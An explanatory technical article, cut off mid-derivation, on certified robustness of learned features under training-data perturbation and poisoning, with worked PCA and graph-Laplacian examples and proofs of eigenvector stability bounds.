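# Certifying that learned features stay stable when the training data are perturbed

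## What a certificate for learned features says

In machine learning, a feature map is a function that turns an input, such as a photograph or a row of measurements, into a number or a vector of numbers. Search engines, clustering programs and classifiers then use those numbers instead of the raw input. People once wrote most feature maps by hand, but most are now learned from data. An algorithm takes a training set of n example inputs and returns a function, and it would have returned a different function if the examples had been different.

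Training data can change through routine processing or through an attack. Awasthi, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Low Dimensional Representations*, point to low-precision machine learning, where engineers keep only a few significant bits of each value and so shift every training point slightly. In data poisoning, an attacker alters the training set so that the learned function misbehaves. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) distinguishes untargeted attacks, which lower performance in general, targeted attacks, which cause errors on chosen inputs, and backdoor attacks, which cause errors only where a hidden trigger pattern is present. Adversarial inputs are a separate threat, in which the attacker makes a small change to an input after training, when the function is fixed, to get a wrong answer. *From Approximation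 to Emergence* (2026) calls this attacker a test-time adversary, as opposed to a training-time adversary, who reaches the data before the learning algorithm does.

A certificate for learned features is a proved upper bound on how much the features can change under every allowed perturbation of the training set. A successful attack gives only a lower bound on the worst-case change. Certificates tend to overestimate that change. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, call a method sound if it certifies a property only when the property holds, and complete if it certifies the property whenever it holds. Their method, like many others, is sound but incomplete, so a model it fails to certify may still be stable.

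### An example with four points

Suppose the training set is the four points (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the points spread out most, which here is the horizontal axis. If the feature of an input is its coordinate along that direction, the four training points have the features 2, −2, 0 and 0.

Suppose an attacker may move each point by at most 0.5. The attacker could move the points to (2, 0.5), (−2, −0.5), (0.5, 1) and (−0.5, −1), which turns the direction PCA returns by 22.5 degrees. The point (0, 1) had a feature of 0 before the attack. The poisoned map gives the unchanged input (0, 1) a feature of 0.38, but it gives 0.84 to the training point that moved from (0, 1) to (0.5, 1). If the training set had been clean and the attacker had moved only the input, from (0, 1) to (0.5, 1), the feature would have been 0.5.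 The feature therefore changes by a different amount depending on whether the attacker moves the training data, the input or both, and a certificate has to specify which of these changes it bounds.

A worse attack than the one above pulls the two horizontal points in to (±1.5, 0) and pushes the two vertical ones out to (0, ±1.5). The points then spread equally in every direction, so PCA may return any direction, including one at 90 degrees to the original. Any valid certificate for this dataset at a distance of 0.5 must therefore be at least 90 degrees. Someone who had tried only the first attack might report that the direction turns by 22.5 degrees.

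### Eigenvectors and norms

Those angles come from an eigenvector calculation that recurs throughout the subject. An eigenvector of a square matrix A is a nonzero vector v that A multiplies by a number λ, called its eigenvalue, so that Av = λv. A symmetric n × n matrix has n eigenvectors of length one at right angles to each other. PCA subtracts the mean of the points (zero here), writes them as the rows of a matrix X, and finds the eigenvectors of XᵀX. For the clean points, this matrix has 8 and 2 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its eigenvectors lie along the two axes and its eigenvalues are 8 and 2. After the first attack, its rows are (8.5, 3) and (3, 2.5), its eigenvalues are 9.74 and 1.26, and the eigenvector for the larger eigenvalue is at 22.5 degrees.

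PCA keeps the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, while methods based on neighbourhood graphs keep eigenvectors with small eigenvalues. In both cases the eigengap is the difference between the last eigenvalue the method keeps and the first one it leaves out. In the clean example the eigengap is 6.

A norm measures the size of a vector or matrix. For a vector x, the Euclidean or ℓ₂ norm is the ordinary length, the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute entry, and the ℓ₁ norm is the sum of the absolute entries. The ℓq norm is (Σ|xᵢ|^q)^(1/q). For a matrix E, the Frobenius norm ‖E‖F is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, and the spectral norm ‖E‖ is the greatest length of Ex when x has length one. The spectral norm is never larger than the Frobenius norm.

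One can also measure input and output vectors in different norms. Awasthi and colleagues do this for a projection Π, which maps each input to its nearest point in a subspace. Their robustness parameter κ = ‖Π‖q→2 is the greatest Euclidean length that Π can give to a vector of unit ℓq norm. If an adversary moves an input by τ in ℓq norm, its projection moves by a Euclidean distance of at most κτ, and some perturbation reaches this bound. For q ≥ 2 and inputs with d coordinates, κ lies between 1 and d^(1/2 − 1/q). On one channel of the CIFAR-10 images, with 1,024 coordinates, they found 200-dimensional projections that kept over 99 percent of the signal with κ between 19 and 21 in the ℓ∞ case, where the maximum is 32.

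Eigenvalues are more stable than eigenvectors. By Weyl's inequality, which *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) reviews, adding a symmetric matrix E moves each eigenvalue by at most ‖E‖. In the four-point example ‖E‖ is 3.5, and the eigenvalues move by 1.74 and 0.74. For eigenvectors, the same monograph gives an example that replaces the 2 × 2 matrix with 1 + t and 1 − t on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere by the matrix with ones on its diagonal and t elsewhere. The leading eigenvector turns by 45 degrees, however small t is. The change has spectral norm √2·t, which is small when t is small but still comparable to the eigengap, 2t. A bound on eigenvector features therefore needs some information about the gap.

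### Two definitions of a robust feature

The best starting definitions come from Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018), in *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*. They looked for any function that is robust while still varying across the data, rather than trying to train a classifier that is both accurate and robust.

Their first definition concerns one function f from ℝᵈ to the real numbers and a distribution D of inputs. The function is (ε, δ, γ) robust if

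Pr over x ∼ D [ some x′ has dist(x, x′) ≤ ε and |f(x) − f(x′)| ≥ δ ] ≤ γ.

A feature f is (ε, δ, γ) robust if the probability is at most γ that an adversary can change its value by δ or more by moving a randomly drawn input by at most ε. If f is a classifier with outputs 0 and 1, then (ε, 1, γ) robustness means that the adversary can lower its accuracy by at most γ. Here ε is a test-time distance, because the input moves while f stays the same. It is better to call this distance τ and use ε for the distance that training points may move.

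The other definition concerns a map F that takes a whole dataset X of n points and returns n feature values, one per point. Take the distance between two datasets to be the largest distance between corresponding points. Then F is (ε, δ) robust for X if

‖F(X) − F(X′)‖ ≤ δ for every X′ with dist(X, X′) ≤ ε,

where the norm is Euclidean over all n values. There is no probability here and no γ. The statement is about one particular dataset and covers every way of moving its points by up to ε each, including ways that move all of them at once. The algorithm also runs again on X′, so the function itself changes.

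On its own, either definition admits useless features such as constant functions, which never change and so are robust for any distance with δ = 0. Garg and colleagues exclude constant functions in the dataset setting by requiring the squared deviations of the n feature values from their mean to sum to 1. This variance condition also fixes the scale. Without it, dividing every feature by a thousand would make the certificate look a thousand times better.

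Features that ignore the data can still satisfy the variance condition. Let F assign 1/√n to the first half of the list and −1/√n to the second half, whatever the points are. For even n, the squares sum to 1 and the mean is zero. Moving the points doesn't change the feature values, so δ is again 0. Garg and colleagues therefore also require that if someone reorders the dataset, each feature value must follow its point to the new position. This F fails that requirement because its values depend only on position in the list.

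Neither condition uses labels, so neither ensures that a feature is useful for a particular task. *Weakly Supervised Contrastive Adversarial Training for Learning Robust Features from Semi-supervised Data* (2025) gives a later definition that does use labels. It scores a feature with two numbers: the smallest expected loss that any predictor can reach with that feature, and the expected value of the largest change that an adversary can cause at a random input. The second number bounds the probability in the first definition of Garg and colleagues. By Markov's inequality, if the expected worst change is g, the probability of a change of δ or more is at most g/δ. A small probability does not guarantee a small expected change, because a rare change can be large enough to make the expectation large.

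### What δ means for a single point

In the dataset definition, δ bounds a total over n points. Suppose m points each change by more than c. Then mc² is less than δ². Setting c = 10δ/√n gives m < n/100, so fewer than one percent of the points can change by more than 10δ/√n. Garg and colleagues interpret δ this way. By the same argument, for any fraction p, fewer than pn points can change by more than δ/√(pn).

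Under the variance condition, a typical feature has size about 1/√n, so the bound of 10δ/√n on 99 percent of the points is small by comparison only when δ is well below 0.1. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, a typical feature has size 0.01, and 99 percent of the points change by at most 0.005. Any single point may still change by as much as 0.05, five times the typical feature size.

For features that sort points into two groups, a more informative count is the number of points that can switch groups. Suppose half of the 10,000 points have the feature value 0.01 and the other half have −0.01. Moving one point from one value to the other adds 0.02² = 0.0004 to the squared total, and δ² is 0.0025, so at most six points can switch completely. This is a strong guarantee for the dataset as a whole, but it doesn't rule out a switch for any particular point.

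### Training points that move and inputs that stay put

f_X is the feature map that an algorithm learns from X. The dataset definition compares f_X(xᵢ) with f_X′(xᵢ′), so both the map and the point change. A bound on this difference is an in-sample certificate. A fixed-input certificate bounds the difference between f_X(x) and f_X′(x), where the input x stays the same and only the training data change. In the four-point example, the in-sample change at (0, 1) was 0.84 and the fixed-input change was 0.38.

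The fixed-input change can be larger or smaller than the in-sample change, and neither certificate implies the other, as two simple maps show. The first map defines the feature of a number x as x minus the mean of the training set. If an attacker shifts every training point to the right by ε, the mean also rises by ε, so the training points keep the same features, but the feature of a fixed input falls by ε. The second map, f_X(x) = x, does not depend on the training data, so its fixed-input change is zero, while its in-sample change at each point equals the distance the point moved.

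A bound on the in-sample change can be converted into a bound on the fixed-input change, and vice versa, if the learned map is known to change slowly. If f_X′ changes by at most L per unit of distance, the two changes at a training point differ by at most Lε. For the PCA feature in the example, L is 1, so adding ε to a bound on one gives a bound on the other. This conversion doesn't work for features defined only on members of the dataset, because the map has no value at a point that is no longer in the dataset. Garg and colleagues describe an extension of their graph features to new inputs, but they hold the training set fixed. Their guarantee for new inputs therefore covers adversarial inputs but not poisoning.

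A derivation in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) shows how much the difference can matter. It bounds the change in average training loss under uniform stability, which means that replacing one training example changes the loss at any fixed example by at most β. Each unchanged example contributes at most β before averaging. The assumption gives no bound for the replaced example, because the input itself is different, so the derivation uses 2M, where M limits the size of any loss. Only one of the n examples is replaced, so this term adds little to the average, and the total change is at most β + 2M/n. If all n examples had changed, every term would have needed the 2M bound.

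Certificates for neural networks are often fixed-input. Sosnin and colleagues state their problem as maximizing a function of the trained parameters over all allowed datasets, and their standard choice of function is a weighted sum of the network's outputs at one input x. Someone who wants to protect the users of a deployed model will usually want this kind of certificate. In-sample certificates suit cases where the dataset itself is of interest, for example when the features sort an existing collection into groups.

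A third comparison, f_X(x) against f_X(x′), concerns adversarial inputs. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) certifies this comparison for encoders, networks that turn an input into a feature vector. It replaces the encoder's output at x with the average output over random Gaussian changes to x, and proves a lower bound on the cosine similarity between the averaged features of a clean input and those of a perturbed one. The theorem does not involve the training set. The term "certified feature" can be confusing because it correctly describes both this guarantee and an in-sample bound.

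### Unchanged features and unchanged labels

Much of the literature on certified poisoning defences certifies the predicted label, which is coarser than the learned features. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026), for instance, describes a defence in which many models train on separate parts of the data and vote on the next token. The predicted token is guaranteed not to change if the attacker cannot poison enough parts to close the vote gap between the top two candidates. The votes may still change a great deal, as may anything inside the models, including their features.

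A feature certificate implies a label certificate when the classifier on top is fixed and its margin is large enough. Suppose a linear classifier assigns labels by the sign of w·f(x) + b. If the feature vector at x changes by at most δₓ, the score changes by at most ‖w‖δₓ, so the label stays the same whenever the original score was further than that from zero. A label certificate does not imply a feature certificate, because features can change without changing the labels. In the four-point example, if the classifier thresholds the feature at 1, each of the inputs (2, 0) and (0, 1) keeps its label after the first attack, even though the feature of (2, 0) falls from 2 to 1.85 and that of (0, 1) rises from 0 to 0.38.

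Labels are easier to certify than features, and they are the right choice for someone who runs one classifier and cares about its decisions. Certifying features matters when other people will build on them, because a feature certificate covers classifiers that nobody has trained yet, provided each has a margin, while a label certificate covers only the classifier it was proved for.

### Which changes to the data are allowed

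Proving a certificate starts with choosing the perturbation set, the collection of datasets that count as allowed. The dataset definition of Garg and colleagues lets every point move by at most ε. Awasthi and colleagues make the same choice for PCA, measuring distance in the ℓq norm. Li, Lai and Cui (2019), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Subspace Learning*, instead use a total budget η, so the attacker may add any matrix ΔX to the data matrix as long as ‖ΔX‖F ≤ η. They remark that some limit is necessary because an attacker without one can easily turn the learned subspace by 90 degrees.

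Sosnin and colleagues consider attackers who can change only a few training examples. In one version, the attacker shifts up to m examples by a bounded amount. In others, the attacker removes them or replaces them with arbitrary new ones. They assume that the attacker knows the model, the data and the training procedure, as is normal for a worst-case guarantee.

Going from ε to η takes one line. If each of n points moves by at most ε in Euclidean distance, then

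‖ΔX‖F² = Σ‖xᵢ′ − xᵢ‖² ≤ nε², so ‖ΔX‖F ≤ √n·ε.

Equality holds when every point moves by exactly ε. A certificate for the budget η = √n·ε therefore covers every attack in which each point moves by at most ε. It also covers attacks that use the whole budget on one point. With 10,000 points and ε = 0.1, the budget is 10, so a single point may move a hundred times as far as before. For the same reason, a certificate for points that each move by at most ε yields one for a total budget of only η = ε. Converting from one kind of certificate to the other and back therefore shrinks the certified bound by a factor of √n.

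In the four-point example, ε = 0.5 corresponds to η = 1. With the budget doubled to 2, the attacker can move (0, 1) to (0, 3) and leave the other three points alone. The spread along the vertical axis then exceeds the spread along the horizontal axis, and the principal direction turns by exactly 90 degrees. A limit of 1 per point rules out this particular attack.

Bounds on the average movement are looser still. Pittas and Pensia (2024), in *Optimal Robust Estimation under Local and Global Corruptions*, study a "weak" local model in which the average Euclidean movement over all points is at most ρ. A budget of η = √n·ε limits the root mean square movement to ε, and an average is never larger than a root mean square. So the set of perturbations that move every point by at most ε lies inside the set with total budget √n·ε, which lies inside the set with average movement at most ε. A certificate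 for the largest set holds for the other two, but it will usually give the weakest numerical guarantee.

Pittas and Pensia's own "strong" model allows a still wider range of perturbations. For every unit vector v, it limits the average of |v·(xᵢ′ − xᵢ)| to ρ. The attacker can move different points in different directions, so in d dimensions the average Euclidean movement can reach ρ√d. For example, independent Gaussian noise of scale ρ in each coordinate moves a typical point by about ρ√d, though its average effect along any one direction stays around ρ. The same factor of √d appears when a certificate in Euclidean distance has to cover changes of at most ε per coordinate, since such a change can have Euclidean length ε√d, or 32ε for an image of 1,024 pixels.

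Replacing a few points altogether is a different attack, which Pittas and Pensia call global contamination because a replaced point can land anywhere. The sample mean moves by at most ρ under either local model, but replacing a single point can move it as far as the attacker likes. Replacements can be converted into a perturbation budget only if the data lie in a bounded region. If no two possible inputs are more than R apart, replacing m points fits within the budget η = √m·R. For greyscale images of 784 pixels with values between 0 and 1, R is 28. To tolerate one replaced image among 10,000 this way, a certificate must have a budget of 28, so it must also tolerate moving all 10,000 images by 0.28 each. Few spectral features are that stable, and methods built for replaced points do better.

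### When two sets of features count as the same

A certificate must also specify how to measure the change in the features. Subtracting the old values from the new ones is wrong for features made from eigenvectors, because their sign is arbitrary. If v is an eigenvector of length one, so is −v, with the same eigenvalue, and software may return either. For example, PCA on the four clean points may give the features 2, −2, 0, 0 on one machine and −2, 2, 0, 0 on another. The raw difference has length 5.66 even though the data are unchanged. For eigenvectors of length one, the raw distance between v and −v is 2, the largest possible between two vectors of that length.

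Garg and colleagues therefore measure the change up to sign, by taking the smaller of ‖F(X) − F(X′)‖ and ‖−F(X) − F(X′)‖. For vectors of length one, this distance is at most √2, which it reaches when the vectors are at right angles. A certificate of √2 or more for such a feature is vacuous because it would hold for any two datasets.

With k features at a time, choosing signs is not enough to align the eigenvectors. Suppose the earlier matrix, with 1 + t and 1 − t on the diagonal, has a third coordinate with eigenvalue 0, and the features use the top two eigenvectors. The small change of size √2·t then turns both eigenvectors by 45 degrees, and no choice of signs brings them back. They rotate within the plane they span, so the plane itself stays the same. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* calls this rotational ambiguity and removes it by comparing the two bases after the best possible rotation,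 min over R of ‖UR − U*‖, where U and U* hold the eigenvectors as columns and R ranges over rotations and reflections. In this example, that distance is 0.

Which transformations of the features a certificate should ignore depends on how the features will be used. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) sets out a hierarchy of transformations. Rotations preserve all distances and angles between the feature vectors of different inputs, so a nearest-neighbour search gives the same results before and after. General invertible linear maps do not preserve distances or angles, but a following linear layer can undo them, so a linear classifier can still produce the same set of labellings. Garg and colleagues rely on this in their result on several features, which bounds the difference between MF_X and F_X′, where M may be any invertible k × k matrix.

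So much freedom can make very different features count as equal. Klabunde and colleagues report the criticism that when there are more features than inputs, all feature matrices of full rank become equivalent. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) adds that for networks whose starting weights have no preferred direction, rotating the activations does not change the distribution of training runs, but applying an arbitrary linear map does. Even allowing rotations is too permissive for some uses. Klabunde and colleagues mention word features in which an axis runs from "dark" to "bright", and that axis loses its meaning when the features are rotated.

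Principal angles compare two k-dimensional subspaces without depending on the choice of basis. The first is the smallest angle between a unit vector in one subspace and a unit vector in the other. Each later angle is found the same way, using only vectors perpendicular to those already chosen in the same subspace, until there are k angles. The cosines of the angles are the singular values of UᵀU* (the square roots of the eigenvalues of that matrix times its transpose). Li and colleagues use the largest angle as their measure of damage. It is 0 when the subspaces coincide and 90 degrees when some direction in one is perpendicular to all of the other.

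These measures are closer to each other than their variety suggests. According to *Spectral Methods for Data Science*, the spectral norm of the difference between the two projection matrices equals the sine of the largest principal angle, and the distance after the best rotation lies between that sine and √2 times it. A short calculation extends the comparison to invertible maps. Suppose that each set of k features has orthonormal columns, meaning that they have length one and are at right angles to each other. Finding the best M is then a least-squares problem, which leaves a Frobenius distance of √(Σ sin² θᵢ), where the θᵢ are the principal angles. For one feature and an angle of 22.5 degrees, the distance up to sign is 0.390 and the distance up to scaling is 0.383. At 90 degrees they are 1.41 and 1. So for orthonormal features, a certificate up to an invertible map is weaker than one up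 to rotation by at most a factor of √2.

In the same calculation, the singular values of the best M are the cosines of the principal angles. A classifier with weights w on the old features needs weights (M⁻¹)ᵀw on the new ones, which can be longer by a factor of up to 1/cos θ, where θ is the largest angle. At 60 degrees this factor is 2, so any remaining error in the features can reduce the classifier's margin by up to twice as much.

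Garg and colleagues ignore a feature's sign because flipping it at every point, including the training data, leaves the classification problem unchanged. This holds only if the classifier is trained after the flip. If an operator recomputes the features on slightly different data but keeps the weights frozen, a flipped sign can reverse the classifier's decisions, and a certificate up to sign does not rule that out. The operator has to fix the sign separately, for instance by choosing a trusted input whose feature is further from zero than a fixed-input certificate lets it move, and requiring that feature to be positive.

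## Certifying features from a neighbourhood graph

A neighbourhood graph has one node for each training point and an edge between any two points that lie close together. Spectral clustering has long used eigenvectors of such graphs to sort points into groups. Garg and colleagues use one of these eigenvectors as a feature and bound how much it can change when every training point moves by up to ε. Their certificate is in-sample and can be computed from the clean dataset alone.

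### From points to a feature

Fix a threshold T before looking at the data, since a threshold computed from the data would move with them. Join points xᵢ and xⱼ by an edge if their distance is at most T. Let A be the n × n matrix with a 1 in position (i, j) for each edge and zeros elsewhere, and let D be the diagonal matrix that holds the number of edges at each point. The Laplacian of the graph is L = D − A. For any vector v that assigns a number to each point,

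vᵀLv = Σ (vᵢ − vⱼ)², summed over the edges.

This sum is the quadratic form of L. It increases when v assigns different numbers to neighbours, and pairs that aren't neighbours don't affect it. Take the points 0, 1 and 2 on a line with T = 1, so the middle point has two neighbours and each end point has one. The assignment (0.71, 0, −0.71) changes gradually along the line, and its sum is 1. The assignment (0.41, −0.82, 0.41) also has length one and mean zero, but it changes more between neighbours, and its sum is 3.

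The smallest eigenvalue of L is always 0, because the sum is 0 for a constant vector. The second eigenvector v₂ has the smallest sum among all vectors with mean zero and length one, and that sum is the second eigenvalue λ₂. In the example, the two assignments are the second and third eigenvectors, with eigenvalues 1 and 3. The feature of xᵢ is the i-th entry of v₂. It meets the variance condition automatically, and reordering the dataset reorders the entries in the same way.

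A small perturbation turns a point into something like one of its neighbours, so a feature that takes similar values on neighbouring points should be robust. This argument is only a heuristic, because the attacker moves all the points at once and the graph changes with them.

### Two graphs that bracket every attack

If each point moves by at most ε, the distance between two points changes by at most 2ε. G⁻ is the graph on the clean points with threshold T − 2ε, and G⁺ is the graph on the same points with threshold T + 2ε. Any pair joined in G⁻ is still within T after the attack, and any pair within T after the attack was within T + 2ε before it. So for every allowed dataset X′, the graph G(X′) contains all the edges of G⁻ and no edge outside G⁺. A proof therefore needs only these two graphs, even though the attacker can choose from infinitely many datasets. T must exceed 2ε, or G⁻ has no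 edges between distinct points.

Write λᵢ⁻ and λᵢ⁺ for the i-th smallest eigenvalues of the two Laplacians, and vᵢ⁻ for the eigenvectors of G⁻. Theorem 1 of Garg and colleagues is that, up to sign,

δ ≤ 2√2 · √r, where r = (λ₂⁺ − λ₂⁻) / (λ₃⁻ − λ₂⁻).

The numerator measures how much the second eigenvalue rises when the threshold grows by 4ε. The denominator is the eigengap of the sparser graph. In the paper's toy example, points in the same cluster are at most 4ε apart, points in different clusters are at least 10ε apart, and T is 6ε. Both G⁻ and G⁺ then consist of two separate pieces, so λ₂⁻, λ₂⁺ and therefore δ are all 0.

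### Proof of Theorem 1

Adding an edge adds a square to the quadratic form, so for every vector v,

vᵀL⁻v ≤ vᵀL(X′)v ≤ vᵀL⁺v.

The eigenvalues follow the same order, so λᵢ⁻ ≤ λᵢ(X′) ≤ λᵢ⁺ for every i. This is because the i-th eigenvalue is the minimum, over all i-dimensional subspaces, of the largest value the quadratic form takes on a unit vector in the subspace. Raising the form everywhere cannot lower that minimum.

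Let u be the feature vector after the attack, which is the second eigenvector of L(X′). Then

uᵀL⁻u ≤ uᵀL(X′)u = λ₂(X′) ≤ λ₂⁺.

So u is a fairly cheap vector for the graph G⁻ as well. Split it as u = αv₂⁻ + βw, where w has length one and is perpendicular to both v₂⁻ and the constant vector, so that α² + β² = 1. No cross term appears in the quadratic form, because v₂⁻ is an eigenvector of L⁻, and w costs at least λ₃⁻. Therefore

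α²λ₂⁻ + β²λ₃⁻ ≤ λ₂⁺, which rearranges to β² ≤ r.

If u pointed far from v₂⁻, it would have a large component along the Laplacian eigenvectors of G⁻ with larger eigenvalues, and the Laplacian quadratic form of G⁻ at u would then exceed its upper bound, λ₂⁺.

|β| is the sine of the angle between u and v₂⁻. The distance between these vectors, up to sign, is √(2(1 − √(1 − β²))), which Garg and colleagues bound by √2·|β|. The argument also holds for X′ = X, because an attacker may leave the data unchanged. The clean and perturbed feature vectors therefore both lie within √(2r) of v₂⁻, so by the triangle inequality they lie within 2√(2r) of each other, as the theorem states.

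The bound reaches √2, and so becomes vacuous, once r reaches 1/4. Adding angles instead of distances gives a tighter bound. Both vectors make an angle of at most arcsin √r with v₂⁻, so the angle between them is at most twice that. Two unit vectors at an angle φ are 2 sin(φ/2) apart, so δ ≤ 2√r. This improves the published constant by a factor of √2 and keeps the bound informative until r reaches 1/2.

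### Two cliques and 50 cross edges

Suppose that at T − 2ε the graph consists of two separate cliques (sets of points that are all joined to each other) of 100 points each, and that at T + 2ε it gains 50 edges between them. The Laplacian at T − 2ε has the eigenvalue 0 twice, and its other eigenvalues are all 100, so λ₂⁻ = 0 and λ₃⁻ = 100. The vector v₂⁻ is 1/√200 = 0.0707 on one clique and −0.0707 on the other. This is the ideal case in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (2007), where points in different clusters have zero similarity and the leading eigenvectors indicate each point's cluster.

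Evaluating the quadratic form of G⁺ at v₂⁻ gives an upper bound on λ₂⁺. Edges inside a clique contribute nothing, and each cross edge contributes (2 × 0.0707)² = 0.02, so the total is 1. The minimum of the form cannot be larger, so λ₂⁺ ≤ 1 and r ≤ 0.01. Theorem 1 then gives δ ≤ 0.283, and adding angles gives δ ≤ 0.2.

If the graph at T equals the graph at T − 2ε, then v₂⁻ is the clean feature vector and the triangle step is unnecessary. The exact distance formula with β² = 0.01 then gives δ ≤ 0.100. This is worth checking when computing the certificate, because comparing two edge lists takes very little computation and a match lowers the bound by a factor of almost three.

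A feature value of size 1/√n changes sign only if it moves by at least 1/√n, so the share of points that flip is at most δ². A bound of δ = 0.100 limits flips to 1 percent, or two of the 200 points, and a bound of 0.283 limits them to 8 percent, or 16 points.

The second figure needs care when the clean graph already contains cross edges, because its features then only approximate ±0.0707. Comparing the signs of both the clean and perturbed features with those of v₂⁻ avoids this problem and gives a better bound. At most two points differ in sign between the clean features and v₂⁻, and at most two between the perturbed features and v₂⁻, so at most four points, or 2 percent, differ in sign between the clean and perturbed features.

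With m points in each clique and c cross edges, the same calculation gives r ≤ 2c/m². Theorem 1 is therefore informative as long as fewer than an eighth of the m² cross pairs come within T + 2ε of each other. For m = 100, that allows up to 1,249 cross edges.

Thin clusters are much more fragile. Replacing each clique with a ring of 100 points, each connected only to its two nearest neighbours, lowers the eigenvalue λ₃⁻ from 100 to 0.0039. A single cross edge then raises λ₂⁺ to 0.00095. The ratio λ₂⁺/λ₃⁻ is 0.24, and Theorem 1 gives a bound of 1.39, just below the vacuous √2. Although this bound is pessimistic, adding that one edge does change the feature by about 0.43.

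An outlier can make the certificate unusable. If we add a 201st point to the two cliques, far from all the others, G⁻ has three connected components. Then λ₂⁻ and λ₃⁻ are both 0, so the denominator is 0 even when ε = 0. The feature is also not uniquely defined, because every mean-zero vector that is constant on each component has an objective value of 0, and the software may return any of them.

### What the square root costs

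In the two-clique example, the bound depends only on the number of cross edges, but the actual change also depends on where they are. If all 50 edges appear and no two share an endpoint, the sine of the angle between the new feature vector and v₂⁻ is 0.010. If all 50 edges meet at one point, the sine is 0.047. The bound is 0.100 in both cases.

A classical alternative is the Davis–Kahan theorem. *Unperturbed* (Eldridge, Belkin and Wang, 2017) gives a version in which adding a symmetric matrix H to a matrix rotates an eigenvector by an angle whose sine is at most ‖H‖ divided by a gap. The gap is the distance from the old eigenvalue to the nearest of the other eigenvalues of the new matrix. This bound has no square root, so it can be much smaller for small changes. But ‖H‖ is the largest effect of H on any unit vector, so it becomes large if even one point gains many edges.

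A variant of the argument keeps only the effect of H on the feature itself. Let v = v₂⁻, and let H be the Laplacian of the edges that G(X′) has beyond those of G⁻. Then (L(X′) − λ₂⁻)v = Hv. Expand v in the eigenvectors of L(X′). The part of v outside the new second eigenvector has length sin θ, where θ is the angle between the two feature vectors, and L(X′) − λ₂⁻ stretches that part by a factor of at least λ₃(X′) − λ₂⁻, which is no smaller than λ₃⁻ − λ₂⁻. So

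sin θ ≤ ‖Hv‖ / (λ₃⁻ − λ₂⁻) ≤ √(Σ cᵢ²) / (λ₃⁻ − λ₂⁻),

where cᵢ is the sum of |vᵢ − vⱼ| over all edges at point i that are in G⁺ but not in G⁻. The final expression no longer depends on X′, so it is a certificate, and it needs only the eigenvalues and one eigenvector of G⁻. The table compares the bounds, with the constant vector left out of the Davis–Kahan calculation because it never changes.

| Sine of the angle to v₂⁻ | 50 cross edges with no shared endpoint | 50 cross edges that meet at one point |
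|---|---|---|
| Actual value when all 50 appear | 0.010 | 0.047 |
| √r, with λ₂⁺ computed exactly | 0.099 | 0.082 |
| √(Σ cᵢ²) over the eigengap | 0.014 | 0.071 |
| Davis–Kahan, ‖H‖ over the gap | 0.020 | 0.51 |

The bound from the sums cᵢ is the smallest of the three in both columns, but this isn't always the case. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it is no larger than the square-root bound with v₂⁻ as the test vector whenever the number of new edges at each point is at most half the eigengap. All three bounds are valid, so anyone who has computed them can report the smallest.

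Eldridge and colleagues point out that even Davis–Kahan is often far too pessimistic when H is random. They study a random graph model in which the chance of an edge depends only on the groups its endpoints belong to. In this model, the total change in a leading eigenvector is close to the classical bound, but the largest change in any one entry is smaller by a factor of about √n, ignoring logarithmic factors. *Robust Tangent Space Estimation via Laplacian Eigenvector Gradient Orthogonalization* (2025) also analyses how stable Laplacian eigenvectors are under random sub-Gaussian noise, whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's.

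An attacker can concentrate the damage on one point, whereas random noise spreads it evenly. When all 50 cross edges meet at one point, that point's feature falls from 0.071 to 0.024, which accounts for nearly all of the change in the feature vector. A bound for random noise therefore can't replace a certificate, even if the noise is the same size as the attack.

### Several features at once

One eigenvector can separate two clusters, but datasets often have more. *Performance Analysis of Spectral Clustering on Compressed, Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements* (2010) notes that with more than two well-separated clusters, the gap between the second and third eigenvalues nearly closes, and bounds on the second eigenvector become uninformative. The individual eigenvectors may then mix freely while the subspace they span hardly changes.

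Garg and colleagues take the eigenvectors v₂ to vₖ₊₁ as k features, and Theorem 2 bounds the change up to an invertible matrix M:

√(Σ ‖M F_X(xᵢ) − F_X′(xᵢ′)‖²) ≤ 2√(2k) · √((λₖ₊₁⁺ − λ₂⁻) / (λₖ₊₂⁻ − λ₂⁻)).

The proof extends that of Theorem 1. Let u be any unit vector in the span of the perturbed features. The Laplacian quadratic form of G⁻ at u is at most λₖ₊₁⁺. Split u into a part in the span of v₂⁻ to vₖ₊₁⁻ and a perpendicular part of length |β|. The perpendicular part contributes at least β²λₖ₊₂⁻ to the quadratic form and the rest at least (1 − β²)λ₂⁻, so β² is at most the ratio in the theorem. The same bound holds for the clean features. By applying the triangle inequality twice, we find that the distance from any unit vector in the perturbed span to the clean span is at most 2√2 times the square root of this ratio. Projecting each of the k perturbed features onto the clean span leaves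 at most that error per feature, which gives the extra factor √k. The projections are combinations of the clean features, and their coefficients form M, which is invertible if the error per feature is below √2. Otherwise the right side of the theorem is at least √(2k), and a diagonal M that only flips signs has at most that error.

The bound is loose even at ε = 0. The two graphs then coincide and nothing has changed, but the numerator becomes λₖ₊₁ − λ₂, so the bound is not zero unless λ₂ = λₖ₊₁. This happens because the proof weights the part of u inside the old span by λ₂⁻, the smallest eigenvalue there. An unchanged vₖ₊₁ has the larger eigenvalue λₖ₊₁, so the proof does not distinguish it from a mixture of v₂ and something outside the span.

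The effect can make the theorem useless. Take three cliques A, B and C of 100 points each, and suppose that at T − 2ε every point of A has exactly 10 neighbours in B and vice versa, while C is connected to neither. The first four eigenvalues are 0, 0, 20 and 100. For k = 2 and ε = 0, the ratio is 20/100 and the bound is 1.79. An invertible M close to zero achieves an error close to √2, which is below the bound, because the perturbed features have total size √2. So Theorem 2 certifies nothing for this dataset, even when the data are not perturbed.

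### A version that vanishes when nothing moves

Adding up the costs of all k features, instead of bounding each vector in the span separately, repairs this. Let U be the n × k matrix whose columns are the perturbed features. Their total cost in G⁻ satisfies

tr(UᵀL⁻U) ≤ tr(UᵀL(X′)U) = Σ λᵢ(X′) ≤ Σ λᵢ⁺,

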